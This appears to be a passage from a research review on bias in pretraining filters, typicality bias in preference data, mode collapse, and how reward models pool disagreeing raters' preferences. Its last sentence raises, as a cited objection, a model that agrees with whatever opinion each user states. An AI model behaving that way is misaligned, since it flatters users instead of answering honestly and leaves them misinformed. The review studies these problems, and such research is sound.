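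This is strong evidence that a pretraining filter can remove one group's writing much more often than another's, but unequal removal alone does not show that a filter has mistaken typicality for quality. This filter used a word list rather than likelihood, so it deleted a page for a single listed word, however predictable the rest of the page was. The C4 list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. A model trained on AAL might assign high probability to a sentence with that word, and the filter would still delete the page. Fixing this requires changing the list, because the choice of reference model has no effect on what the filter removes.

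The type of filter also affects whose mentions are removed from web text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl, each mentioning about 128,000 identifiable people. The C4 word list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of the mentions of Western men. Quality filters removed a larger share of the mentions of men. One that used Wikipedia as its reference removed 12.7 percent for Western women and 15.1 percent for Western men, and one based on WebText removed 33.1 and 44.6 percent. The pattern was the same for people with origins in formerly colonised countries. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but their figures support this only for filters that target harmful text. The figures also describe the people mentioned in the text, not the people who wrote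 it.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people. A separate list of slurs had flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences about cisgender people. Two students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. This probably isn't the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

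### Sixteen filters and African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 scoring filters on equal numbers of AAL and SAE pages from RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered collection of web text. The filters included perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia, the DataComp-LM classifier, the FineWeb classifier for educational value, and several language models that rate text directly. Others detected English or toxic language.

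Thirteen of the 16 filters, including those for English and toxicity, gave AAL pages a lower average score than SAE pages. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little AAL.

One possible explanation is that many of the "AAL" pages weren't in AAL. Deas and colleagues chose them with the same dialect model that Dodge and colleagues had used. Three native speakers of AAL found features of the variety in only 23 to 45 percent of the C4 documents they checked that the model had labelled as AAL. The model did worst when it was most confident, and the test of the 16 filters used only pages that it considered at least 80 percent likely to be AAL. In C4, the native speakers found AAL features in fewer than a third of such pages. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or musicians'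 names, and in *AboutMe* the Wikipedia classifier favoured pages about music.

The same problem affects the 42 percent figure for the C4 word list. Some of the deleted documents were probably spam or lists of rap songs. In the test of 16 filters, the AAL pages were also about a third shorter than the SAE pages, and several of the filters favour long documents. The result was consistent across many filters, which suggests that pages of this kind are at a disadvantage, but the test does not show how much of that disadvantage is due to dialect.

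A second experiment used AAL from transcripts of conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the filters scored the transcripts higher than the other two sources, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. But transcripts are rare on the web, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAL in a corpus more than the filters do.

They also counted the documents labelled as AAL in 12 public corpora. The share was 0.18 percent in RedPajama-v2, 0.07 percent in C4 and about 0.03 percent in FineWeb. It was only 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, the version of FineWeb that keeps pages with high predicted educational value. Mislabelling makes these numbers uncertain, but the thirtyfold difference between the two FineWeb corpora suggests that filtering for educational value removes nearly all of this material.

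The AAL that survives is often a poor sample of the variety. The native speakers judged that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by an AAL speaker. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and some came from companies imitating AAL in advertisements. About 12 percent of the C4 documents labelled as AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric. The native speakers also considered roughly a quarter of the AAL texts stereotypical, though they hardly agreed on which ones.

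### Does removal make models worse for these groups?

Developers have to filter web text, and the experiments in the previous section show that a good filter can improve a model's average scores. AAL speakers also ask models about science or medicine, so they might benefit from a filter even if it removed much of the writing in their variety. Filtering can also protect them. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 word list removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotypical.

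The opposing argument is that a model trained on less of a group's writing will work less well for that group. Dodge and colleagues describe this as a direct consequence of removal, but did not train any models to test it. Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which dialogue systems worked less well for speakers of minority dialects. Such a gap could exist without any filter, because people publish much less text in these dialects. Gururangan and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Leo Gao in which very strict filtering with a GPT-3-style classifier made a model worse at its tasks. This shows that filtering can be too strict, but not that the groups whose text is removed suffer more than others.

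The evidence that filters improve models has a similar gap. Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAL, so a higher average score may not reflect how well a model serves AAL speakers. A direct test would train two models on the same number of tokens, one using a standard filter and the other using a filter that keeps more AAL, and compare how well they understand AAL speakers' requests. The models could be as small as those in the filtering experiments, so the test need not be expensive.

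Such a test should measure the model's understanding separately from how it writes, because African American users in a 2025 study cited by Deas and colleagues preferred chatbots that replied in SAE. The source of the added text also matters, since loosening a filter could mostly let in lyrics, spam and imitations of AAL. Lucy and colleagues note that some authors may not want their writing in training data at all.

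All of these audits used English text, and their results may not carry over to other languages. CCNet compares Gujarati pages with a much smaller Wikipedia than it uses for English, so it may rate ordinary text as unusual more often in Gujarati than in English. Language filters can also remove pages that mix languages. Lucy and colleagues found that one common program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the East Asian pages it removed included a Chinese translation alongside the English, and others were in English but contained names that the program misidentified as another language.

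## How a taste for familiar text enters preference data

Quality filters affect what a base model learns, and raters' choices in post-training affect which responses it then produces. The finished assistant often gives far less varied responses than the base model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that answered five requests for a joke about coffee with the same pun on "mugged". Researchers had mostly blamed this loss of variety, known as mode collapse, on training algorithms. Zhang and colleagues argue that much of it comes from the preference data, because raters favour text that feels familiar.

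### A model of what raters reward

Psychology research has found that people come to like things just by encountering them often, which is called the mere-exposure effect. They also tend to judge text as truer and better when it has high processing fluency, meaning that it is easy to take in. They think easily remembered things are more likely, and they are less critical of claims that fit what they already think. A rater comparing two equally good responses may therefore prefer the more conventional one without noticing.

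Zhang and colleagues express this as an equation for the reward that raters implicitly give:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here u is the true usefulness of response y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the response under the base model, and ε is noise that is the same for every response to a prompt. The base model's log-likelihood stands in for familiarity because the model learned from a huge amount of human writing. The number α is the strength of the typicality bias, and if it is zero, raters reward only usefulness.

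Raters choose between responses rather than reporting r, so the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into choices. The probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The subtraction cancels the noise. If the two responses are equally useful, it leaves only α times the difference in their log-likelihoods, and α can be estimated from raters' choices.

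### Evidence from preference datasets

The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They tested whether a response's average log-likelihood per token under a base model predicted which of the two got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both large open base models, with standard errors of about 0.07.

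This is a moderate effect. The difference in log-likelihood within a pair had a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats per token. When two responses differ by that much, the more typical one has a little over half the perplexity of the other, and the fitted model predicts that raters will prefer it about 59 percent of the time. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean to one above raises a response's chance of winning by 17 percentage points with Llama and 19 with GLM. The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

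But two equally correct responses may not be equally good. One may be clear and the other rambling, and clear prose is probably easier to predict, so a rater who rewards clarity could look like one who rewards familiarity. Length could have a similar effect, because short texts tend to have a lower average log-likelihood, as the first section explained, and raters may find longer responses more helpful because they contain more. The regression did not adjust for clarity or length, so some of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for better answers.

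Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four widely used preference datasets and counted how often a base model gave the higher likelihood to the preferred response. If likelihood and preference were unrelated, this would happen half the time. The ranges below cover five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preferred response had higher likelihood |
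|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the lowest figure could be due to chance. The effect was weakest on TL;DR, one of only two datasets labelled entirely by people. Research on human psychology does not directly explain the UltraFeedback labels, which came from GPT-4, yet the rates there are about the same as on HelpSteer2. GPT-4 may have learned people's tastes in training, or the more typical responses may have been better on average.

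These percentages do not adjust for quality. A version of *Verbalized Sampling* submitted to the ICLR conference describes the same numbers as the base models' "inherent alignment with human preferences", which sounds more like good judgement than bias. *When are likely answers right?* gives this reading some support. It finds that a response's probability is often related to its correctness, though this depends on the task, the model and the decoding method. The HelpSteer regression is better evidence of bias because it at least holds correctness fixed.

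### How a small bias narrows a model's output

When developers train a model on these rewards, they usually subtract a KL penalty of strength β. For a single prompt, the model π should then maximise

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The first section gave the solution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why it is the best choice, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

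β · ln Z − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

With the biased reward, the formula for π* contains the factor exp(α · ln π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already in the formula gives

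π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(u(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Without bias, γ is 1, and equally useful responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the probability of common responses at the expense of rare ones. A weaker KL penalty makes the effect stronger. Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
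|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (γ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| α equal to β (γ = 2) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| α four times β (γ = 5) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

A rare response can still become common if it is enough better than the alternatives. If the base model makes it ten times less likely than another response, it must be more useful by (α + β) · ln 10 to become equally likely, compared with β · ln 10 when raters are unbiased. Typicality bias should therefore matter most for jokes, stories and other tasks with many equally good answers. A more accurate reward model would not solve the problem, because it would reproduce the raters' bias.

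### The size of the effect

The value of α from HelpSteer cannot simply go into the formula for γ. With β = 0.1, for example, an α of 0.57 would give γ = 6.7, and joke A would get 97 percent of the probability. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. For responses that are all T tokens long, the matching exponent is

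γ = 1 + α / (βT)

For jokes of 20 tokens, γ is then only about 1.29, and the three probabilities become 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. For responses of 200 tokens, γ is 1.03, which hardly sharpens the distribution at all. So the HelpSteer result is much better evidence that raters have a bias than that the bias has a large effect on the trained model.

Differences in length can reverse the sign of α. Suppose a response of 100 tokens averages −1.0 nats per token and one of 200 tokens averages −0.9. The longer response is more typical per token, but its total log-likelihood is −180, compared with −100 for the shorter one. A rater who prefers the longer response therefore seems to favour typical text by the per-token average but unusual text by the total. The paper's October 2025 revision does not correct for this. Its derivation requires only that α be positive, but a positive value per token does not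 guarantee a positive value for whole responses. Repeating the regression with total log-likelihood, and with length as a separate variable, would be a more direct test.

The formula also uses one model both to measure familiarity and as the reference for the KL penalty. In practice, developers often use the model produced by supervised fine-tuning as the reference. If π_SFT is that model and π_base is the base model, the optimum is instead

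π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · π_base(y | x)^(α/β) · exp(u(x, y)/β)

The bias still favours text that is typical under the base model, but fine-tuning may have removed much of the variety before the bias has any effect.

### Other causes of mode collapse

If biased preferences were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the loss of diversity should happen when a model first trains on preference data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tests this by following two model lineages, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, direct training on preference pairs and reinforcement learning. Instruct's diversity collapsed during training on preference pairs, as the theory predicts. Think's diversity had already collapsed during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning later increased its diversity on most tasks. The two lineages ended up with similarly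 low diversity. They trained on different data, so when diversity collapses may depend on the data.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) explains how supervised fine-tuning could narrow the range of a model's output without any preference data. The example answers cover a narrower range of content than pretraining text does, and a model that learns to imitate them picks up that narrow range along with their helpful style.

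To measure the loss of variety, Springer and colleagues had models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other features. Stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied among assistants. Preference training may have contributed, because these were finished assistants. The researchers' own fine-tuning experiments give more direct evidence. The models that fitted the fine-tuning data best wrote the least varied stories, and more examples reduced variety further.

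In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that more fine-tuning data had the opposite effect. They measure diversity by the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For the three jokes above, this probability is 0.38 in the base model, 0.50 at γ = 2 and 0.85 at γ = 5. Its reciprocal, an effective number of jokes, falls from 2.6 to 2.0 to 1.2.

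Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the assistants gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the people surveyed did (the range of the models' medians). With enough fine-tuning data, all four came close to the human level. The researchers repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, this time measuring how similar the programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, the ratio of model similarity to human similarity ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratio closer to 1, whether it started above or below.

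Errors in a model's learned probabilities can also either reduce or increase the diversity of its responses. Suppose two answers are equally common, so that two random responses match half the time. A model trained on one small sample might learn probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a model trained on another might learn 0.4 and 0.6. The two models' probabilities average to the correct 0.5, but two responses from the same model match with probability 0.52. Random error of this kind reduces diversity. A systematic error can outweigh this effect, for example if a model starts with its probability spread too widely and has too little data to correct the spread.

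The two sets of results are compatible because in both cases the models moved towards the diversity of their fine-tuning data. Springer and colleagues used data with a narrow range, while survey answers reflect the variety of the people who gave them. Neither set rules out typicality bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more preference data does not remove a bias that the raters share.

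Reinforcement learning may add to the problem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and says the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse. If three jokes earn the same reward, a model that always tells one of them scores as well as a model that tells all three. The KL penalty can also favour majority responses when raters disagree, an effect called preference collapse.

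*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the token probabilities that models use when generating text, rather than the training that produced them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it repeatedly gave Valparaíso in Chile. Across 14 language models, they found that a few valid continuations had most of the probability, while many other valid ones ranked much lower, scattered among invalid ones.

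This is a problem for the simplest remedy, raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. In the typicality-bias model, applying a temperature of γ to whole responses would exactly undo the sharpening and give

π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/(α + β))

This restores the base model's balance between equally useful responses, but it also weakens the preference for useful responses over poor ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a similar problem in practice, because much of the probability that a higher temperature moves away from the top tokens goes to invalid tokens.

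### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that requires no retraining. The user asks for several responses and a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The reasoning is that even a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the user requests. A request for one joke therefore produces the same joke every time, while a request for a set produces several different jokes, because a typical set is varied. Asking for probabilities as well may produce something close to the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

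They tested this idea by asking for the name of a US state. With an ordinary prompt, the answer was California 95 percent of the time. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 states, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in the RedPajama pretraining text.

For creative writing, the researchers collected 30 responses to each prompt, asking for one response at a time, a plain list of five, or a list of five with probabilities. They scored diversity from 0 to 100 by how much the responses differed in meaning, which they measured with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. The table shows averages across models.

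| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one response at a time. But asking for a plain list of responses provided about two-thirds of that gain on poems, three-fifths on stories and nearly nine-tenths on jokes. On poems, the plain list did slightly better than verbalized sampling with two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. A model judge gave both methods slightly lower quality scores than single responses. The largest drop was on stories, at nearly 3 points out of about 59.

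Human raters saw a clearer benefit from the probabilities for stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, the variety of stories averaged 2.74 for single responses, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. For jokes the averages were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list.

Longer lists may add more variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for different numbers of answers at a time, and got the most diverse set by asking for all of them at once. Zhang and colleagues kept their lists short because quality fell when they asked for too many responses together. They needed six separate lists of five to get 30 responses, and the same joke could appear in several of them. A model writing one long list has all its earlier answers in context, which makes repetition easier to avoid.

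Asking for several responses does not restore all of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method recovers about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Springer and colleagues also found that assistants wrote more varied stories when asked for several at once, though still less varied than those base models wrote. They propose instead adding short descriptions of topic and content to the pretraining documents, so that the model learns to write a description before each text. During fine-tuning, the model learns to answer from a given description but not which description to choose, so that choice stays as varied as it was in pretraining. In the best case they tested, diversity fell about a sixth as much as with ordinary fine-tuning.

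The success of verbalized sampling is not strong evidence that typicality bias causes mode collapse. The prompt also increased diversity in a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training, so it can help even when raters' preferences have played no part.

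## Minority viewpoints when preferences are pooled

Typicality bias concerns wording, but raters also disagree about what a good response should say. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, and others prefer a secular one. A standard reward model gives each response the same score for everyone, so people with uncommon preferences may not get the response they want, even when it is written in ordinary language.

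### How a reward model averages disagreement

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and 70 of them prefer A. The reward model learns from the prompt, the responses and the choices, but it does not see who made each choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit gives A a higher reward than B by

ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

This difference preserves the size of the split but not its cause. 30 of the 100 people may firmly prefer B, or all 100 may lean towards A and pick B 30 percent of the time. Only the first case involves a minority whose view could be lost.

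When a program uses the scores to pick the best response, A always wins, so the split disappears. Accuracy tests also treat A as the right answer. A reward model that ranks A first agrees with 70 percent of the labels, and the other 30 percent count as its errors, even if the question has no right answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which models predicted the majority's choices well but minority raters' choices poorly.

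### Preference learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with more than two responses. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model cannot see, such as a rater's identity. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival ranked below it. For a set of n responses, the equivalent score is

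BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the probability that a random rater prefers a to b, and the sum runs over all the other responses b. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often.

The result holds because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model makes each response's average predicted win rate equal to its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

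The response with the most points may not be the majority's first choice. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins because everyone ranks it first or second, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. The choice of responses to compare can therefore change which one the reward model scores highest.

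Votes also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. The high-income applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80 percent of users with high incomes and +20 to the rest. Including it has an average value of 3.2, but 80 percent of raters vote against it, so the reward model gives higher scores to responses that leave it out. If the information were worth only +1 to low-income students, the votes would be the same, but the average value would be −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always rank responses by average value from comparisons alone.

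Pooling ranks responses correctly by average value if the hidden differences between raters act like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be an advantage, because otherwise a small group with extreme preferences could decide the outcome.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

A minority can also lose out after the reward model has learned the split perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to the KL penalty. For the 70/30 example, the optimum derived in the previous section gives

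π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · (0.70 / 0.30)^(1/β)

The table shows the resulting percentages of A and B.

| Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 70/30 | 99.98/0.02 |
| 90/10 | 95/5 | 99.998/0.002 |
| 10/90 | 21/79 | 99.8/0.2 |

The trained model matches the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the raters' 7-to-3 odds to the tenth power. At β = 1, a reference model that favours A increases the majority for A, while one that strongly favours B makes B, the raters' minority view, the trained model's usual answer.

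Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. They focus on reference models that give almost no probability to one response. Removing the penalty for departing from the reference model would not help, because a model that only maximises reward always gives the more popular response, even if the raters split 51 to 49.

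Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output. For a single prompt, the model maximises

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − ln π(y)]

The solution makes π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)), which gives 70/30 in the example whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the first version produced unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model's scores for them are unreliable.

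Xiao and colleagues therefore applied preference matching only to responses above a chosen probability threshold under the reference model, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. This makes the text readable, but it relies on typicality to decide which responses make sense, so an unusual but sensible response may fall below the threshold.

To test the revised method, the researchers sampled pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between how the trained model and the reward model split their preference within each pair, where zero is a perfect match. Preference matching reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. The remaining gap is large. Llama's 1.57 is what a model would score on a pair if it always chose a response to which the reward model gave a 21 percent share. Responses also became more than twice as long,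 and the entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, fell in both cases.

The experiment did not test whether minority opinions survived. The prompts came from a general dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and two responses to the same prompt could differ in length or wording while expressing the same view.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

If raters disagree about the boiling point of a liquid, some of them are wrong. When most know the answer, pooling removes the others' mistakes, and a model that matched the raters by giving the wrong answer 30 percent of the time would be worse. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. But when most raters share a misconception, pooling rewards it and preference matching would still give it most of the probability, so correcting it requires evidence other than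 the raters' preferences.

On questions of value or taste, a majority is not evidence of a correct answer. Pooling preferences on these questions discards information about who wants what, which could have helped the model serve both groups. The college chatbot, for example, could ask about a student's family income before deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant. In other cases, most people may accept several responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants in Malaysia to judge responses to 107 prompts. For 79 percent of the prompts, a majority supported more than one response, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one response that most annotators accepted. That percentage is a rough estimate, because each prompt received just three annotations.

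Many disputes involve both facts and values. Two people may disagree about nuclear power because they expect different costs or because they weigh the same risks differently, and a rater's choice between two responses does not show which reason applies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises pairwise comparisons for omitting raters' reasons and the strength of their preferences.

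Some minority preferences may also be harmful. *Position* (2026), which endorses much of the case for representing diverse values, argues that developers should first set limits that no preference can override. It accepts that such limits would exclude many real preferences.

### Whose opinions reward models reflect

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A similar comparison used PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the responses. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the reward model. The choice of reward model affected agreement more than the demographic group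 did.

The order of the groups was fairly consistent across models in the US surveys, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models' scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were a weaker match for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. But ranks do not show how large the differences are. The method may also favour reward models whose scores are close together, because the nearly equal percentages they produce can resemble a divided population even when the models have not captured its opinions. Most of the data dates from 2024.

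Raters are only one source of a reward model's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two open model families, and traces differences in their values to the base models. The differences persisted when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A more representative group of raters may therefore not remove all of the bias.

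### Whose opinions assistants express

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 US survey questions about economics. In one test, each model answered repeatedly as a survey participant. In the other, it estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer. The table shows the average error, meaning the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey.

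| Model | Answering: base | Answering: post-trained | Estimating: base | Estimating: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the expressed opinions much less representative, but it improved the estimates for two of the three models. The assistants evidently still had information about minority views that they rarely expressed when answering as participants. The base models were not especially accurate either, since giving every answer an equal share would have given an error of 0.271. The base models did better on a second measure that counts near misses as smaller errors. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of pooling.

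More recent models also give concentrated answers. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked GPT-6-sol eight policy questions from Korean national surveys. When the model was given no description of a person to imitate, its answers differed from the public's by an average of 41 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from the test, which used a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model repeat the same answer. But when the model played 640 different Korean citizens, the gap was still 31 points, and raising the temperature to 1 did not reduce it. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, the model matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

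The model sometimes disagreed with the majority. On one question about climate strategy, 70 percent of the public chose the first of two positions, but the model chose it only 1 percent of the time when it had no person to imitate. It also strongly favoured the less popular position on two other questions. An assistant can thus express a much narrower range of opinions than the public and still disagree with most people.

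Other evidence suggests that post-training loses little useful information. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared Llama 2's base model with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions. The base model usually argued for one side. The chat model's answers were more alike, but they presented both sides much more often. On a smaller set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated most of the material missing from the chat model's answers as unhelpful. Much of the variety that the base model spread across different answers appeared in a single, longer answer from the chat model.

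An answer that presents both sides may still leave many people feeling unrepresented. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people in the United States to judge eight models' answers to 60 questions about values. They grouped participants by their agreement with one another's statements, and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective. The average answer covered 39 percent of the viewpoints. Coverage was 48 percent when groups were weighted by size, so larger groups' viewpoints were covered somewhat more often.

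A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 52 percent on the weighted measure, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Models therefore often left the largest group unsatisfied, in addition to smaller ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, making it harder for their average to reach 4. The study is compatible with Lake and colleagues' results, because its questions typically had about six viewpoints rather than two, and people may not feel represented by an answer that mentions their view.

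Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a problem at an earlier stage, when developers choose which responses raters will compare. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared the responses people preferred with the responses of 21 models. The comparison used two dimensions of values, one from traditional to secular and the other from security to self-expression. The models' English responses matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores, and nearly all of these responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

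If raters never see a response that favours traditional values, their choices cannot show that they would have preferred one. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four responses in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets included such a response, and 30 percent included one that favoured security. Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. This method resembles verbalized sampling but is meant to improve the preference data rather than the final output. It also improved training towards all four kinds of values. Sampling responses from 21 different models did not solve the problem.

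### Alternatives to a single reward

One alternative is to model the distribution of raters' scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each response, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tested this on data that combined ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. A standard reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on 25 percent of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Ranking responses by the low end of their predicted range reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent.

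This worked for harmful responses because a strong objection was a good reason to avoid them. For opinions, the same rule could let a few strongly opposed raters block a response that most people value. The predicted range also cannot reliably measure how much each group cares, because it comes from comparisons.

A model could instead give each opinion as often as people hold it, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls distributional pluralism. A good overall match can hide serious errors, as Wu and Bodhwani show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) with an example of two equally large groups. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose an option, a model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall figure of 50 percent right. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises the related objection that a model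 may match the population on average and still agree with each user who states an opinion.

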